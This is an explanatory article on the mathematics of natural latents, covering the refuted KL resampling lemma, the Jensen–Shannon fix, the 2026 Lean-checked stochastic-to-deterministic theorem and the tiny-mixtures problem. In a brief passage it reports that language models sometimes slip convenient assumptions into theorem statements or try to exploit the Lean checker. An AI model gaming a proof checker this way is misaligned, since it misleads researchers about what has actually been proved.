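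The next day's post, Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), starts with a stochastic natural latent whose three errors are each at most ε. The lemma gives a Λ̃ with one redundancy error equal to zero and the other at most 9ε.

By symmetry, the mediation error is also at most 9ε. The three stochastic conditions each require a different one of X1, X2 and Λ to separate the other two, so the lemma still applies if X1 and Λ swap roles. Redrawing X1 given X2 produces the same joint distribution as redrawing Λ given X2, because both make X1 and Λ independent given X2. After the swap, the lemma therefore bounds the mediation error.

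The second half of the proof turns Λ̃ into a function of X2. It uses a latent that has no larger errors and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other latent lowers one error without raising another. A small change to this latent can't reduce a weighted sum of the errors. This condition gives an equation with one part that depends only on X1 and another that depends only on X2, so both parts must be constant. So if some value of X2 leaves two values of the latent possible, those values imply exactly the same distribution for X1.

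Merging such values leaves the mediation error unchanged, because the merged value predicts X1 just as the separate ones did. It can't increase the redundancy errors either, because it only makes the latent coarser. Once all such values are merged, each value of X2 allows only one value of the latent, so X2 determines the latent. The latent's remaining uncertainty given X1 then equals the stochastic redundancy error. The result is a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε, 0 and 9ε.

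A reader illustrated the theorem with a bathroom mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples. The air temperature explains the connection between them but can't be determined exactly from either, so it is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is low or high enough to fog the mirror. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

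The Pareto step requires one redundancy error to be exactly zero. One of the pair explained in the comments that Pareto-optimal latents don't have the merging property in general, and that the resampling step was "load bearing".

### The step that fails

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were studying the proof to improve its constant, as part of a project with the research group Dovetail. Gillen had already commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and made him suspicious. Harwood and Gillen recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found the flaw after about 20 hours and then spent several days checking it. They reported it in October 2025 in a comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

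Shrinking the errors is valid, but the approximation is valid only when Q/P is near 1 for each outcome. Shrinking doesn't ensure this, because it reduces the probabilities of Λ's original values by the same factor under both distributions, so their ratios stay the same.

Suppose P gives an outcome probability z, and Q gives it probability z/100. For small z, the KL divergence is about 3.6z nats, while its approximation, twice the squared Hellinger distance, is about 1.6z. Making z smaller reduces both, but the divergence stays about 2.2 times the approximation. If Q instead gives the outcome probability z/10¹², the ratio is about 13.

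Wentworth and Lorell accepted the flaw after working through the mathematics and the code. One of them had at first thought the step might be valid because the error in the approximation goes to zero, but the approximation itself goes to zero just as fast, so the relative error remains.

The geometric argument in the third step is sound for the Hellinger distance. In nats, the KL divergence is never less than the squared Hellinger distance, so small KL errors at the start guarantee a small Hellinger error after the redraw. The conversion back to KL fails because a bounded distance can't limit a divergence that has no upper bound.

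### A ratio without an upper limit

Gillen and Harwood's counterexample puts nearly all the probability on one outcome. After the redraw, the redundancy error is more than ten times the larger of the two original errors, but the lemma allows at most nine times. They computed it with SymPy, a program for symbolic and high-precision mathematics, because floating-point arithmetic produced occasional errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug before accepting the result. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own searches and attributed them to numerical error.

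Lorell then varied the parameters to see how bad the failure could get. His code defines eight probabilities, one for each combination of three binary variables, in terms of a, b, c, d and r. The arrangement below is a reconstruction that reproduces the limit he reported.

| | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0, X2 = 0 | a | a |
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | d | c |
| X1 = 1, X2 = 0 | rb | b |
| X1 = 0, X2 = 1 | c | c |

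The values b and c are tiny, so the observables almost always agree. When both observables are 0, Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and when both are 1, Λ is almost certainly 0. The error from redrawing Λ comes from the third row, where X1 = 1 suggests that Λ is 0, but X2 = 0 suggests that 0 and 1 are equally likely. For large r, the original Λ in this row is nearly always 0, as X1 suggests. The redrawn Λ̃ is drawn according to X2, so it is 1 half the time, even though that value is almost impossible given X1 alone.

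Lorell set b = 10c and let c go to zero with r fixed. The ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones then approaches

5(r + 1)/11.

Since r can be any positive number, we can make the bound fail for any proposed constant n by choosing r larger than 2.2n and then making c small enough. All eight probabilities are positive, so the lemma's assumption holds throughout.

One of Lorell's test cases has a = 0.25, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20 million. The third row then has a total probability of w = 2 × 10⁻⁸³. The errors are easiest to follow as multiples of w:

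- r2 is about 1·w bits. Someone who knows X2 = 0 is unsure about Λ by one bit, and learning that X1 = 1 removes that bit.
- r1 is about 0.00001·w bits, because X1 = 1 already makes Λ = 0 nearly certain.
- The error after the redraw is ½h(w) − w, where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This comes to (½ log₂(1/w) − 0.28)·w, or about 137·w bits.

The ratio is therefore about 137. The limit formula gives about 9 million for the same r, but c would have to be far smaller for the ratio to approach that. When r is large, the ratio is roughly ½ log₂(1/w), so it grows very slowly as w shrinks. It is 4.7 at w = 0.001 and passes 9 only when w falls below about 1 in 390,000. A search over ordinary-looking distributions could easily miss ratios above 9, as the August search did.

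### Good mediators fail too

In Lorell's test case, Λ is a poor mediator, with a mediation error of about 0.69 bits. The lemma had no condition on mediation, but the theorem that used it was about natural latents, whose mediation error is small. Perhaps a weaker lemma that assumed good mediation could have repaired the proof.

Gillen and Harwood also had an example for this case, in which the error after the redraw was 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. The August experiments had suggested a factor of about 1. Gillen soon added another example "where the ratio goes to infinity".

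The following example shows the same thing by direct calculation, with simpler numbers. A warehouse has two smoke alarms. Alarm X2 goes off on a fraction q of days. Alarm X1 goes off on half of those days, at random, and on no other days. Let Λ be a copy of X1.

The mediation error and r1 are both zero because Λ and X1 are the same variable. The only nonzero error is r2. On a day when X2 goes off, a coin toss decides whether X1 does, so r2 is exactly q bits.

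Now redraw Λ given X2. On days when X2 goes off, Λ̃ is a new coin toss, unrelated to the one that decided X1. On a quarter of those days X1 is silent and Λ̃ is 1. Someone who knows only that X1 is silent gives this a probability of about q/4, so each such day costs them about log₂(4/q) bits of surprise. Subtracting the part that knowing X2 wouldn't remove leaves

I(Λ̃;X2|X1) ≈ q(¼ log₂(1/q) + 0.36).

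When q is one in a million, this is 5.3 times the original error, and the ratio grows without limit as q falls. The mediation error of Λ̃ is the same, because X1 and Λ̃ are interchangeable coin tosses given X2. So the redraw weakens both conditions that it had to preserve for the August proof to work.

Replacing the constant with a more complicated formula in terms of the errors doesn't work either. If we take N independent warehouses and bundle each kind of variable into one, all the errors multiply by N. We can keep the total original error at 0.01 bits by making q smaller as N grows, but the error after the redraw still goes to infinity. Any valid bound must therefore also depend on something else, such as how many values the variables can take.

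The alarm example doesn't refute the theorem about deterministic latents. The original Λ is already a deterministic natural latent, since X1 determines it exactly and X2 leaves only q bits of uncertainty about it. The August proof replaces Λ with a worse latent.

### The Jensen–Shannon replacement

On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

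JS(P,Q) = ½D_KL(P‖M) + ½D_KL(Q‖M).

If a fair coin decides whether to draw a sample from P or from Q, JS(P,Q) is the number of bits the sample gives, on average, about which distribution it came from. It can't exceed one bit, whereas the KL divergence can be infinite.

Let e1, e2 and e_med be the errors in the three conditions, as before but with JS in place of KL. Lorell's statement redraws the latent given X1. For a redraw given X2, the indices swap, and the new errors satisfy

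- e2(Λ̃) = 0
- e1(Λ̃) ≤ (2√e2 + √e1)²
- e_med(Λ̃) ≤ (2√e2 + √e_med)².

If all the original errors are at most e, each new one is at most 9e, the same constant claimed for KL in the August lemma. Lorell also gives a simpler bound, 5(e1 + e2 + e_med), which is 15e when all three errors equal e.

The proof works because the square root of the JS divergence is a metric. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The argument can therefore follow the same three steps as before, without shrinking the errors or approximating anything. For the redundancy condition, the steps contribute √e2, √e1 and another √e2. The last step again uses the fact that averaging can't push distributions further apart. Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random distributions and a search for counterexamples, and found no violation.

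The two measures behave quite differently for the smoke alarms. The table gives the redundancy error that starts at r2 and the one the redraw creates, both as multiples of q.

| Chance q that X2 goes off | KL before | KL after | JS before | JS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5.3 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10.3 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1 | 20.3 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

By the JS measure, the redraw introduces a slightly smaller error than the original one. Lorell's bound allows 1.25, so it is loose by a factor of more than four here.

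A commenter suggested that KL fails because it averages under the first of its two distributions. The original errors average under the original distribution, so they give almost no weight to outcomes that are rare there. The error after the redraw averages under the new distribution, where those outcomes can be far more common. In the alarm example, the outcome that raises the error is X2 going off while X1 is silent and the latent is 1. This never happens with the original latent, but it happens on a quarter of alarm days after the redraw.

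Wentworth and Lorell had proved a KL bound that measures the error from the original distribution throughout. If Λ is redrawn from X2, and the result is then redrawn from X1, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most r1 + r2. For the alarms, this divergence is about 0.86q. But a proof that continues with Λ̃ needs the error measured from the distribution of Λ̃, and that error has no bound.

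JS(P,Q) is never more than half of D_KL(P‖Q), so a latent with KL errors of at most ε has JS errors of at most ε/2, and at most 4.5ε after the redraw. But no fixed multiple of the JS error bounds the KL error, as the table shows. This matters because the uniqueness theorems and the diagram rules are stated in terms of KL error. A diagram's KL error splits exactly into one term per variable, but its JS error doesn't. JS errors also can't add up across many independent copies of a system, because JS never exceeds one bit.

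Some readers of Lorell's post defended KL as the more principled choice, because it measures how much an agent loses by treating an approximate diagram as exact. Lorell was unsure whether to switch all the earlier work to JS, and wanted a better justification for either measure.

### What depended on the lemma

When they first accepted the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that it was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". It invalidated fewer published results than this suggests. The KL lemma was false, and so the first half of the August proof that a stochastic latent implies a deterministic one was invalid. The Pareto argument has no known error, but without the redraw it has no starting latent. The JS lemma can't simply replace the KL lemma, because the Pareto argument minimises errors measured in KL.

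The refutation doesn't affect the uniqueness theorems. The deterministic bound of ε_med + r1 + r2 dates from July 2024, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, and its proof doesn't use resampling. The 2023 theorem does, but it resamples given all of X, which is harmless. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which appeared more than a year before the lemma, uses a different construction that redraws each observable given all the others.

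The refutation mainly removed the reason for setting stochastic latents aside. The deterministic uniqueness theorem was as strong as before, but without the proof it might apply to fewer systems.

The conjecture itself still looked true. In November 2025 Harwood reported numerical tests in which the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one. A proof that used a different method followed in August 2026.

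## The 2026 theorem linking stochastic and deterministic latents

The stochastic conditions are easier to test in data than the deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that a researcher can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any such triple satisfies all three stochastic conditions, with one of the variables as the latent.

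The stronger uniqueness theorem needs a deterministic latent. In the first draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell settled for stochastic latents because they worried that the deterministic conditions would apply to too little of the real world. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one over the same observables, they wouldn't have to choose between the stronger theorem and the broader conditions. But the errors might grow in the conversion, and any growth would multiply the bounds that depend on the conversion.

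### The bounty

For the $500 bounty of April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that it would be acceptable for the errors to grow by a factor of 2 or 3. The bound had to hold for errors of any size and shrink to zero along with the stochastic errors. Without the second requirement the problem is trivial, because some deterministic latent always exists if its errors may be large.

An obvious approach is to round the stochastic latent and prove that some rounding keeps all three errors small. This was hard even in very simple cases. One commenter studied two flips of a coin whose chance of heads is either k or 1−k, with equal probability. When k is near zero, the best deterministic latent is the coin's bias. At about k = 0.08, a constant becomes better, as measured by the largest of the three errors. The commenter couldn't find a construction that switched from one to the other at the right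 point.

### Partial results

After the August 2025 proof failed, several people looked for another one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that redrawing a latent to fit one diagram after another adds only a small multiple of the diagrams' errors. Lorell found numerical counterexamples for arbitrary diagrams, but the conjecture still seemed to hold for the natural latent diagrams. The pair then proved it for the two redundancy diagrams with help from a language model. Their result is the previous section's bound, that redrawing Λ from one observable and then from the other moves the distribution by at most r1 + r2, the sum of the stochastic redundancy errors.

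Let P be the original distribution, Q2 the result of redrawing Λ from X2, and Q12 the result of redrawing Λ first from X1 and then from X2. The proof splits D_KL(P‖Q12) exactly into D_KL(P‖Q2) + D_KL(Q2‖Q12). The first term is r2. For the second, Q2 and Q12 both draw Λ using X2 alone. Q2 averages P(Λ|X1,X2) over X1, and Q12 averages P(Λ|X1) with the same weights. Averaging can't increase a KL divergence, so the second term is at most r1.

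Harwood approached the problem from the other side, by asking how bad the best deterministic latent can be. If Λ is a function of the pair (X1,X2), then someone who knows X1 can be no more uncertain about Λ than about X2, so H(Λ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1). Three latents are also available for any distribution:

- A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2).
- A copy of X1 has only one error, H(X1|X2).
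- A copy of X2 has only one error, H(X2|X1).

The best deterministic latent therefore has total error at most the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had total error at least a fixed fraction of that minimum.

Harwood and Gillen published their attempts to prove such a lower bound in January 2026. One assumed that all three stochastic errors were small and tried to derive a contradiction. Another treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy errors of a mixture are at most the average of the errors of its parts, but a lower bound needs the reverse inequality. The reverse inequalities they tried gave an unbounded factor.

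A reader then showed that this plan can't work in general. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error of either kind, yet I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits. A general proof therefore has to consider latents that keep part of an observable and discard the rest.

Another contributor looked for a deterministic latent that preserves information. The mediation error of any latent is

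ε_med = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ) + I(X;Λ).

Suppose some function Δ of the observables gives as much information as Λ about X1, about X2 and about the pair. Its mediation error then equals that of Λ. Since Δ is a function of X, its entropy is I(X;Δ), which equals I(X;Λ), and so

H(Δ|X1) = I(X;Λ) − I(X1;Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1) = r1.

The contributor's version bounded this entropy by twice the largest stochastic error, but by the chain rule it is exactly r1. Replacing Λ with Δ would therefore add no error. However, Δ may not exist, for example for some pairs of correlated bits.

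### Two bits that disagree 11% of the time

Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability 0.11. Each has half a bit of entropy given the other, and their mutual information is also half a bit. The table compares three deterministic latents with the stochastic latent that has the smallest total error. The stochastic latent, which follows the form that Harwood and Gillen found numerically, is a fair coin toss when the bits disagree and equals their shared value about 95% of the time when they agree. Redundancy errors are conditional entropies for the deterministic latents and conditional mutual informations for the stochastic one, all in bits.

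| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, X1 | Redundancy, X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Best stochastic latent | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

The best deterministic total error is 1.82 times the stochastic one. This is the worst case for fair bits, since the ratio peaked at 1.818 when Harwood and Gillen varied the probability of disagreement. They showed that their stochastic latent is a local minimum of the total error, but not that no other latent does better. Once the bits disagree more than a quarter of the time, a constant appears to be the best stochastic latent too, and the gap between the two totals disappears.

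In their searches, making 0 and 1 unequally likely didn't raise the ratio. With three possible values for each observable, tens of hours of automated searching produced ratios clustered around 1.79. Larger tables were harder to check because the optimizer kept getting stuck in local minima. They also found the exact case and Lorell's Jensen–Shannon lemma encouraging. They thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

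The factor depends on how one combines the errors. The bounty asked about the largest of the three, not their sum. For the two bits, a slightly noisier stochastic latent brings all three errors to 0.092 bits. The best deterministic latent by this measure is whether both bits are 1, and its largest error is 0.25 bits, or 2.7 times as large. A commenter on the bounty had reported random searches in which all the simple deterministic latents on a list were more than five times worse by the largest error.

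### The theorem of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the conjecture in terms of the sum of the errors. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, there is a function Δ = f(X1,X2) such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1;X2|Δ) + H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ].

The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables can take. In the original proof it was 1771.

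This goes beyond the bounty's requirements in two ways. The observables determine Δ exactly, and the same Δ works for every Λ because the left side doesn't depend on Λ. Alice and Bob agree on P(X), so both can use the same Δ even if their own latents are quite different.

Lorell had spent about a month getting frontier language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He considered the result too ugly to write out in prose, so the argument exists only as code. One later version, which lowered the constant, combines maximal correlation with Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation possible between a number computed from X1 and a number computed from X2. It is zero when the observables are independent and one when their joint probability table splits into separate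 blocks. The table must split this way if the two observables share information and have an exact natural latent.

With a Lean proof, a reader who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. This mattered here because language models sometimes add convenient assumptions to a theorem before proving it. Another researcher had formalized the conjecture by hand before the proof appeared, and a short piece of connecting code showed that Lorell's proof settles that version too. The researcher also ran the proof through a stricter checker that looks for attempts to exploit Lean itself. Another reader had spent about two weeks on the same task with Anthropic's model Fable, and gave up after the model had found and repaired flaws in its own argument dozens of times.

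The proof doesn't construct Δ. For finite observables there are finitely many candidates, because a function of X1 and X2 amounts to a way of grouping the cells of their joint table. If X1 and X2 are single bits, there are 15 groupings, few enough to check by hand. A three-by-three table has 21,147, and a four-by-four table has about ten billion. So for a large dataset, the theorem guarantees that a good deterministic latent exists but gives no practical way to find it. Lorell listed a constructive proof as one of the things he wanted next.

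Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, later proved a version in Lean for any number of observables. It covers weak redundancy, strong redundancy and the cases in between, but its constant depends on the number of observables.

### From 1771 towards two

The failed proof would have given a factor of 9, and the numerical searches suggested about 2. Lorell expected the true constant to lie between 2 and 5, and his tests repeatedly gave 1.838. Readers and their models soon lowered the proved constant to 698 and then to 96.

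A Lean proof by one of the contributors raised the lower bound on C to 1.948, so the searches that stopped near 1.82 had missed the worst distributions. The best possible constant is between 1.948 and 96.

A direct calculation for the coin example, with a uniformly distributed bias and two batches of 1000 flips, also gives a factor of about two. The true bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, but a noisier latent has a smaller one. Alice can draw a value from a distribution centred on the overall frequency of heads, with three times the variance of the bias given all 2000 flips. Each of the three errors is then ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62 bits.

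To get a deterministic latent, she can round the frequency of heads in the first batch. The best step size is about 0.08 for a bias near one half, and smaller for biases closer to 0 or 1. The second batch then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, and the mediation error is 0.53 bits. The total is 1.25 bits, twice that of the noisy latent. Longer batches don't change either total, because the best step size shrinks in proportion to the sampling error.

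Lorell wants a smaller constant partly to get a better proof. If the true value is 2, a proof that gives 500 probably depends on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

Because the bound applies to the sum of the errors, Δ can have a much larger mediation error than Λ, as long as the total stays within the bound. One commenter wanted a theorem that instead held the mediation error fixed and compared only the redundancy errors.

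That version is false. Another commenter posted a counterexample by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which uses the same pair of disagreeing bits. Λ reveals X1 with probability 0.01, independently of both bits, and otherwise shows a blank. The blank leaves the half bit of shared information unexplained, so the mediation error is 99% of 0.5, or 0.495 bits. The redundancy error comes only from the 1% chance of revealing X1 and is 0.005 bits.

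A deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 0.495 bits cannot be constant, because a constant has an error of 0.5 bits. It must divide the four cells of the table into at least two groups. Separating two cells in the same row means that X1 no longer determines the latent, and separating two in the same column does the same for X2. Each separation adds 0.25 bits of redundancy error. The four cells form a ring, in which each cell shares a row with one neighbour and a column with the other, and dividing a ring takes at least two cuts. The redundancy errors therefore add up to at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times the figure for the stochastic latent. The ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals X1 more rarely.

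A stochastic latent can choose at random between two deterministic latents, so its mediation and redundancy errors can take any values on the line segment between theirs. A deterministic latent is a grouping of cells, so it can't be 1% of the way from a constant to a copy of X1. In this example, however, the stochastic latent has no advantage in total error, since its two errors and the constant's both sum to 0.5 bits.

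The failure also disappears if the mediation error is allowed to rise slightly. Here, an extra 0.005 bits is enough to admit the constant. For this family of examples, if Δ may have up to twice the mediation error of Λ, the ratio of redundancy errors is at most 2. It is an open question whether such a rule works for every distribution.

A related question is whether one constant works for every weighting of the errors. If an agent weights mediation error w times as heavily as redundancy error, the published theorem implies a bound with the constant C·max(w, 1/w), because reweighting changes the ratio between the two sides of the inequality by at most that factor. For an agent that cares ten times as much about mediation, the constant is therefore 960 instead of 96. A proof for all weights at once would remove the extra factor.

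### From a stochastic latent to a shared one

Chaining the theorem with the uniqueness bounds gives a result calculated from the published theorems. Let S be the total stochastic error of an agent's latent Λ, and let Δ be the deterministic latent that the new theorem provides.

Λ is a mediator and Δ is redundant, so the deterministic theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, with the two redundancy errors kept separate, gives

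H(Δ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2).

In the other direction, Δ is the mediator and Λ is the redundant latent. The chain-rule version of the 2023 theorem gives

I(Λ;X|Δ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Δ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The 2023 theorem also needs the two latents to be independent given X, which holds automatically because Δ is a function of X. Between them, the two right-hand sides contain each error of Λ and each error of Δ exactly once. The errors of Δ add up to at most C·S, and therefore

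H(Δ|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Δ) ≤ (C + 1)·S.

Λ nearly determines Δ, and Δ contains nearly all of Λ's information about the observables. The end-to-end constant is C + 1, currently 97, so if each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, the combined loss is at most 3 × 97ε = 291ε.

| C | Status | End-to-end constant | Largest S that guarantees a loss under 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | first proof | 1772 | 0.0006 bits |
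| 96 | improved proof | 97 | 0.010 bits |
| 1.948 | no constant below this is possible | 2.948 | 0.34 bits |

Alice and Bob can each derive this for their own latent and use the same Δ as their common vocabulary. If they choose different deterministic latents, Δ_A and Δ_B, each within the theorem's bound, the uniqueness theorem still limits H(Δ_A|Δ_B) + H(Δ_B|Δ_A) to the sum of the two latents' total errors, which is at most 2C times the total error of the best stochastic latent.

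The disagreeing bits meet the uniqueness part of that bound exactly. Alice might choose the constant and Bob the copy of X1, which tie for the smallest total error at 0.5 bits each. The constant gives no information about X1, so the two latents differ by a full bit. Uniqueness is therefore weakest where the best deterministic latent changes from one kind to another.

For the coin, the proved factor of 96 is far too large to help. The noisy latent has a total error of 0.62 bits, so the theorem only guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 60 bits. A constant latent has an error of just 3.9 bits, which is all the information the two batches share. That shared information grows by half a bit each time the batches double in length, so they would have to be about 2¹¹² times as long before the theorem guaranteed anything better than a constant latent. If the factor were 2, the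 theorem would guarantee something better for batches of 1000.

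## When the two agents' predictions differ slightly

So far, Alice and Bob have assigned exactly the same probability to every combination of values of the observables X. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition Agreement on Observables. The agents can still disagree about anything outside X. The abstract of their 2025 paper describes the theorems as robust only to errors in the natural latent conditions. When readers asked about errors in the agreement condition, Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems aren't always robust to them, and said he expected the problem to arise when agents update their predictions on new information.

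The August 2026 theorem doesn't help, because its latent Δ depends on P(X). Two agents with slightly different distributions may need different versions of Δ.

### A million-bit cable

Wentworth (2024) gave the standard counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A cable carries a string of a million random bits. X1 is the input and X2 is the output. If the cable works, X2 equals X1. If it is broken, X2 is a random string independent of X1.

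Alice is nearly sure that the cable works, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, that it is broken. Bob is equally sure that it is broken. Their distributions, P and Q, are therefore mixtures of the same two components with the weights reversed.

When the strings match, Alice assigns the outcome about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does, and she expects a match almost every time, so D_KL(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. The same argument with mismatched strings gives about 50 bits for D_KL(Q‖P). Fifty bits is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row provide that a coin has two heads, but it is tiny compared with the two million bits in the strings.

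Alice's latent is X1 itself, so its mediation error is zero and X1 determines it exactly. X2 fails to determine it only if the cable is broken, which would leave a million bits unknown, so the redundancy error is about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, so it has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the mutual information between the strings under Q, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost perfectly natural, even though Alice's carries a million bits about X and Bob's carries none.

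With strings of N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the divergence is about n bits, the errors are about N × 2⁻ⁿ, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is 2^(n/2), the errors shrink towards zero as n grows, but the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the divergence can bound that difference.

### Small divergences are no safer

Fifty bits is still a strong disagreement, but a direct calculation on a variation of the example shows that even a divergence of a hundredth of a bit is not always harmless.

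Bob's distribution stays the same, but Alice now assigns probability 0.001 to the cable working. Her latent is the shared string if X1 and X2 match, and a blank if they don't. Given this latent, the strings are essentially independent. Someone who has seen one string is unsure only whether the latent is that string or a blank, so each redundancy error is h(0.001), or 0.011 bits.

| | Wentworth's example | Variation |
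|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability that the cable works | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.001 |
| Bob's probability that the cable works | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| D_KL(P‖Q), bits | 50 | 0.039 |
| D_KL(Q‖P), bits | 50 | 0.0014 |
| Largest error of Alice's latent, bits | 10⁻⁹ | 0.011 |
| Largest error of Bob's latent, bits | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Information about X in Alice's latent, bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Information about X in Bob's latent, bits | 0 | 0 |

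Both agents now think the cable is almost certainly broken, yet their latents differ by a thousand bits. The KL divergence depends on how likely an outcome is under each distribution, not on how much structure the outcome contains. Alice expects the cable to work one time in a thousand. When it does, Bob is about 40 bits more surprised than she is, which adds only about 0.04 bits to the divergence after weighting by that probability. The strings also share a million bits when the cable works, and the same weighting gives the thousand-bit difference between the latents.

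We can make the numbers as extreme as we like. Suppose Alice assigns the working cable a probability of 10⁻⁶, Bob assigns it 10⁻¹⁸, and the strings are 10¹² bits long. Both divergences and all the errors are then below 0.00005 bits, but the latents differ by a million bits.

When the two agents' predictions differ slightly, the errors and the divergence can all go to zero while the difference between the latents goes to infinity, so no formula that uses only those quantities can give a valid bound. This is a worse problem than a large constant. With the factor of 96 from August 2026, the bound still goes to zero as the errors do, so latents with small enough errors get a useful guarantee.

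A valid bound also has to depend on the size of the observables. If two distributions differ by moving a fraction δ of the probability, a standard inequality limits the change in an N-bit variable's conditional entropy to at most δN bits plus roughly h(δ). The mediation error is a difference between two such entropies, so it changes by at most about twice that. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.025 bits for single bits and about 2000 bits for million-bit strings.

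*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes the fragility of Gács and Körner's common information as "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem". The two problems are the same for exact latents, but a tiny mixture seriously damages approximate latents only when the rare component contains a great many bits.

### Whether the failure matters

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in the argument for natural latents, but adds that the agents could in principle settle such disagreements by experiment, because their predictions differ. In the cable example, one transmission is enough. If the strings match, Bob has nearly a million bits of evidence that the cable works, which outweighs his 50 bits of doubt. If they don't match, Alice knows the cable is broken. Either way, the two agree about the next transmission, provided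 nobody touches the cable in between. The loophole matters more when the agents can't run such a test or nobody has thought of one.

Some readers of the June 2024 post doubted that robustness was desirable. One gave the example of two competing theories of neural activity. A single experiment might settle which is right, and people who read about it would then reorganize their concepts, even though the result takes few bits to state. Another reader compared the problem to phase changes, where a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the system, and hoped only that such points would be rare. On this view, Alice and Bob are right to use different latents because their beliefs about the cable are very different. That is a fair description of the original example, but it is less convincing for the variation, where both are at least 99.9% sure of the same thing.

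The post discusses replacing the KL divergence with another measure of closeness, since P and Q are intuitively very different distributions. Wentworth was reluctant because he hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which needs information measures. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a similar negative result for a class of neural networks and construct a different distance that, when small, guarantees similar representations.

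For natural latents, it would not be enough to require that the two agents' distributions have a small Jensen–Shannon divergence or differ in only a small share of the probability. In the variation, the divergence is under 0.02 bits and only 0.1% of the probability is moved. Limiting the ratio between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for every outcome would exclude the example, where the ratio reaches about 2⁴⁰. But the agents would then have to agree closely about events that almost never happen, which are the hardest to learn about.

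Wentworth's post also suggests basing the theory on a single true distribution of the environment, with both agents looking for latents that are natural over it. The uniqueness theorems would then apply directly. But the agents can't observe this distribution, so they can't check the errors the theorems depend on. For example, Bob calculates a mediation error of a billionth of a bit, but the true error is a million bits if the cable works.

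### Comparing what each value means

The post's other proposal is to choose the latents more carefully. Each agent redraws every observable given all the others, using their own distribution, and takes the redrawn set X′ as their latent. Alice's X′ nearly always contains the transmitted string, and Bob's nearly always contains random noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about X, but given a value of X′, the agents' predictions about X differ by only about 100 bits on average.

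In July 2024 Wentworth extended this into a general bound. For n observables, the chain rule gives

E[ D_KL( P(X|X′) ‖ Q(X|X′) ) ] ≤ (n+1) · D_KL(P‖Q),

where the average is over values of X′ under P. The divergence between the agents' joint distributions of X and X′ is D_KL(P‖Q) plus one term for each redrawn observable, and each term is at most D_KL(P‖Q). The exact value of the left-hand side is this total minus the divergence between the agents' distributions of X′ alone, which the proof ignores.

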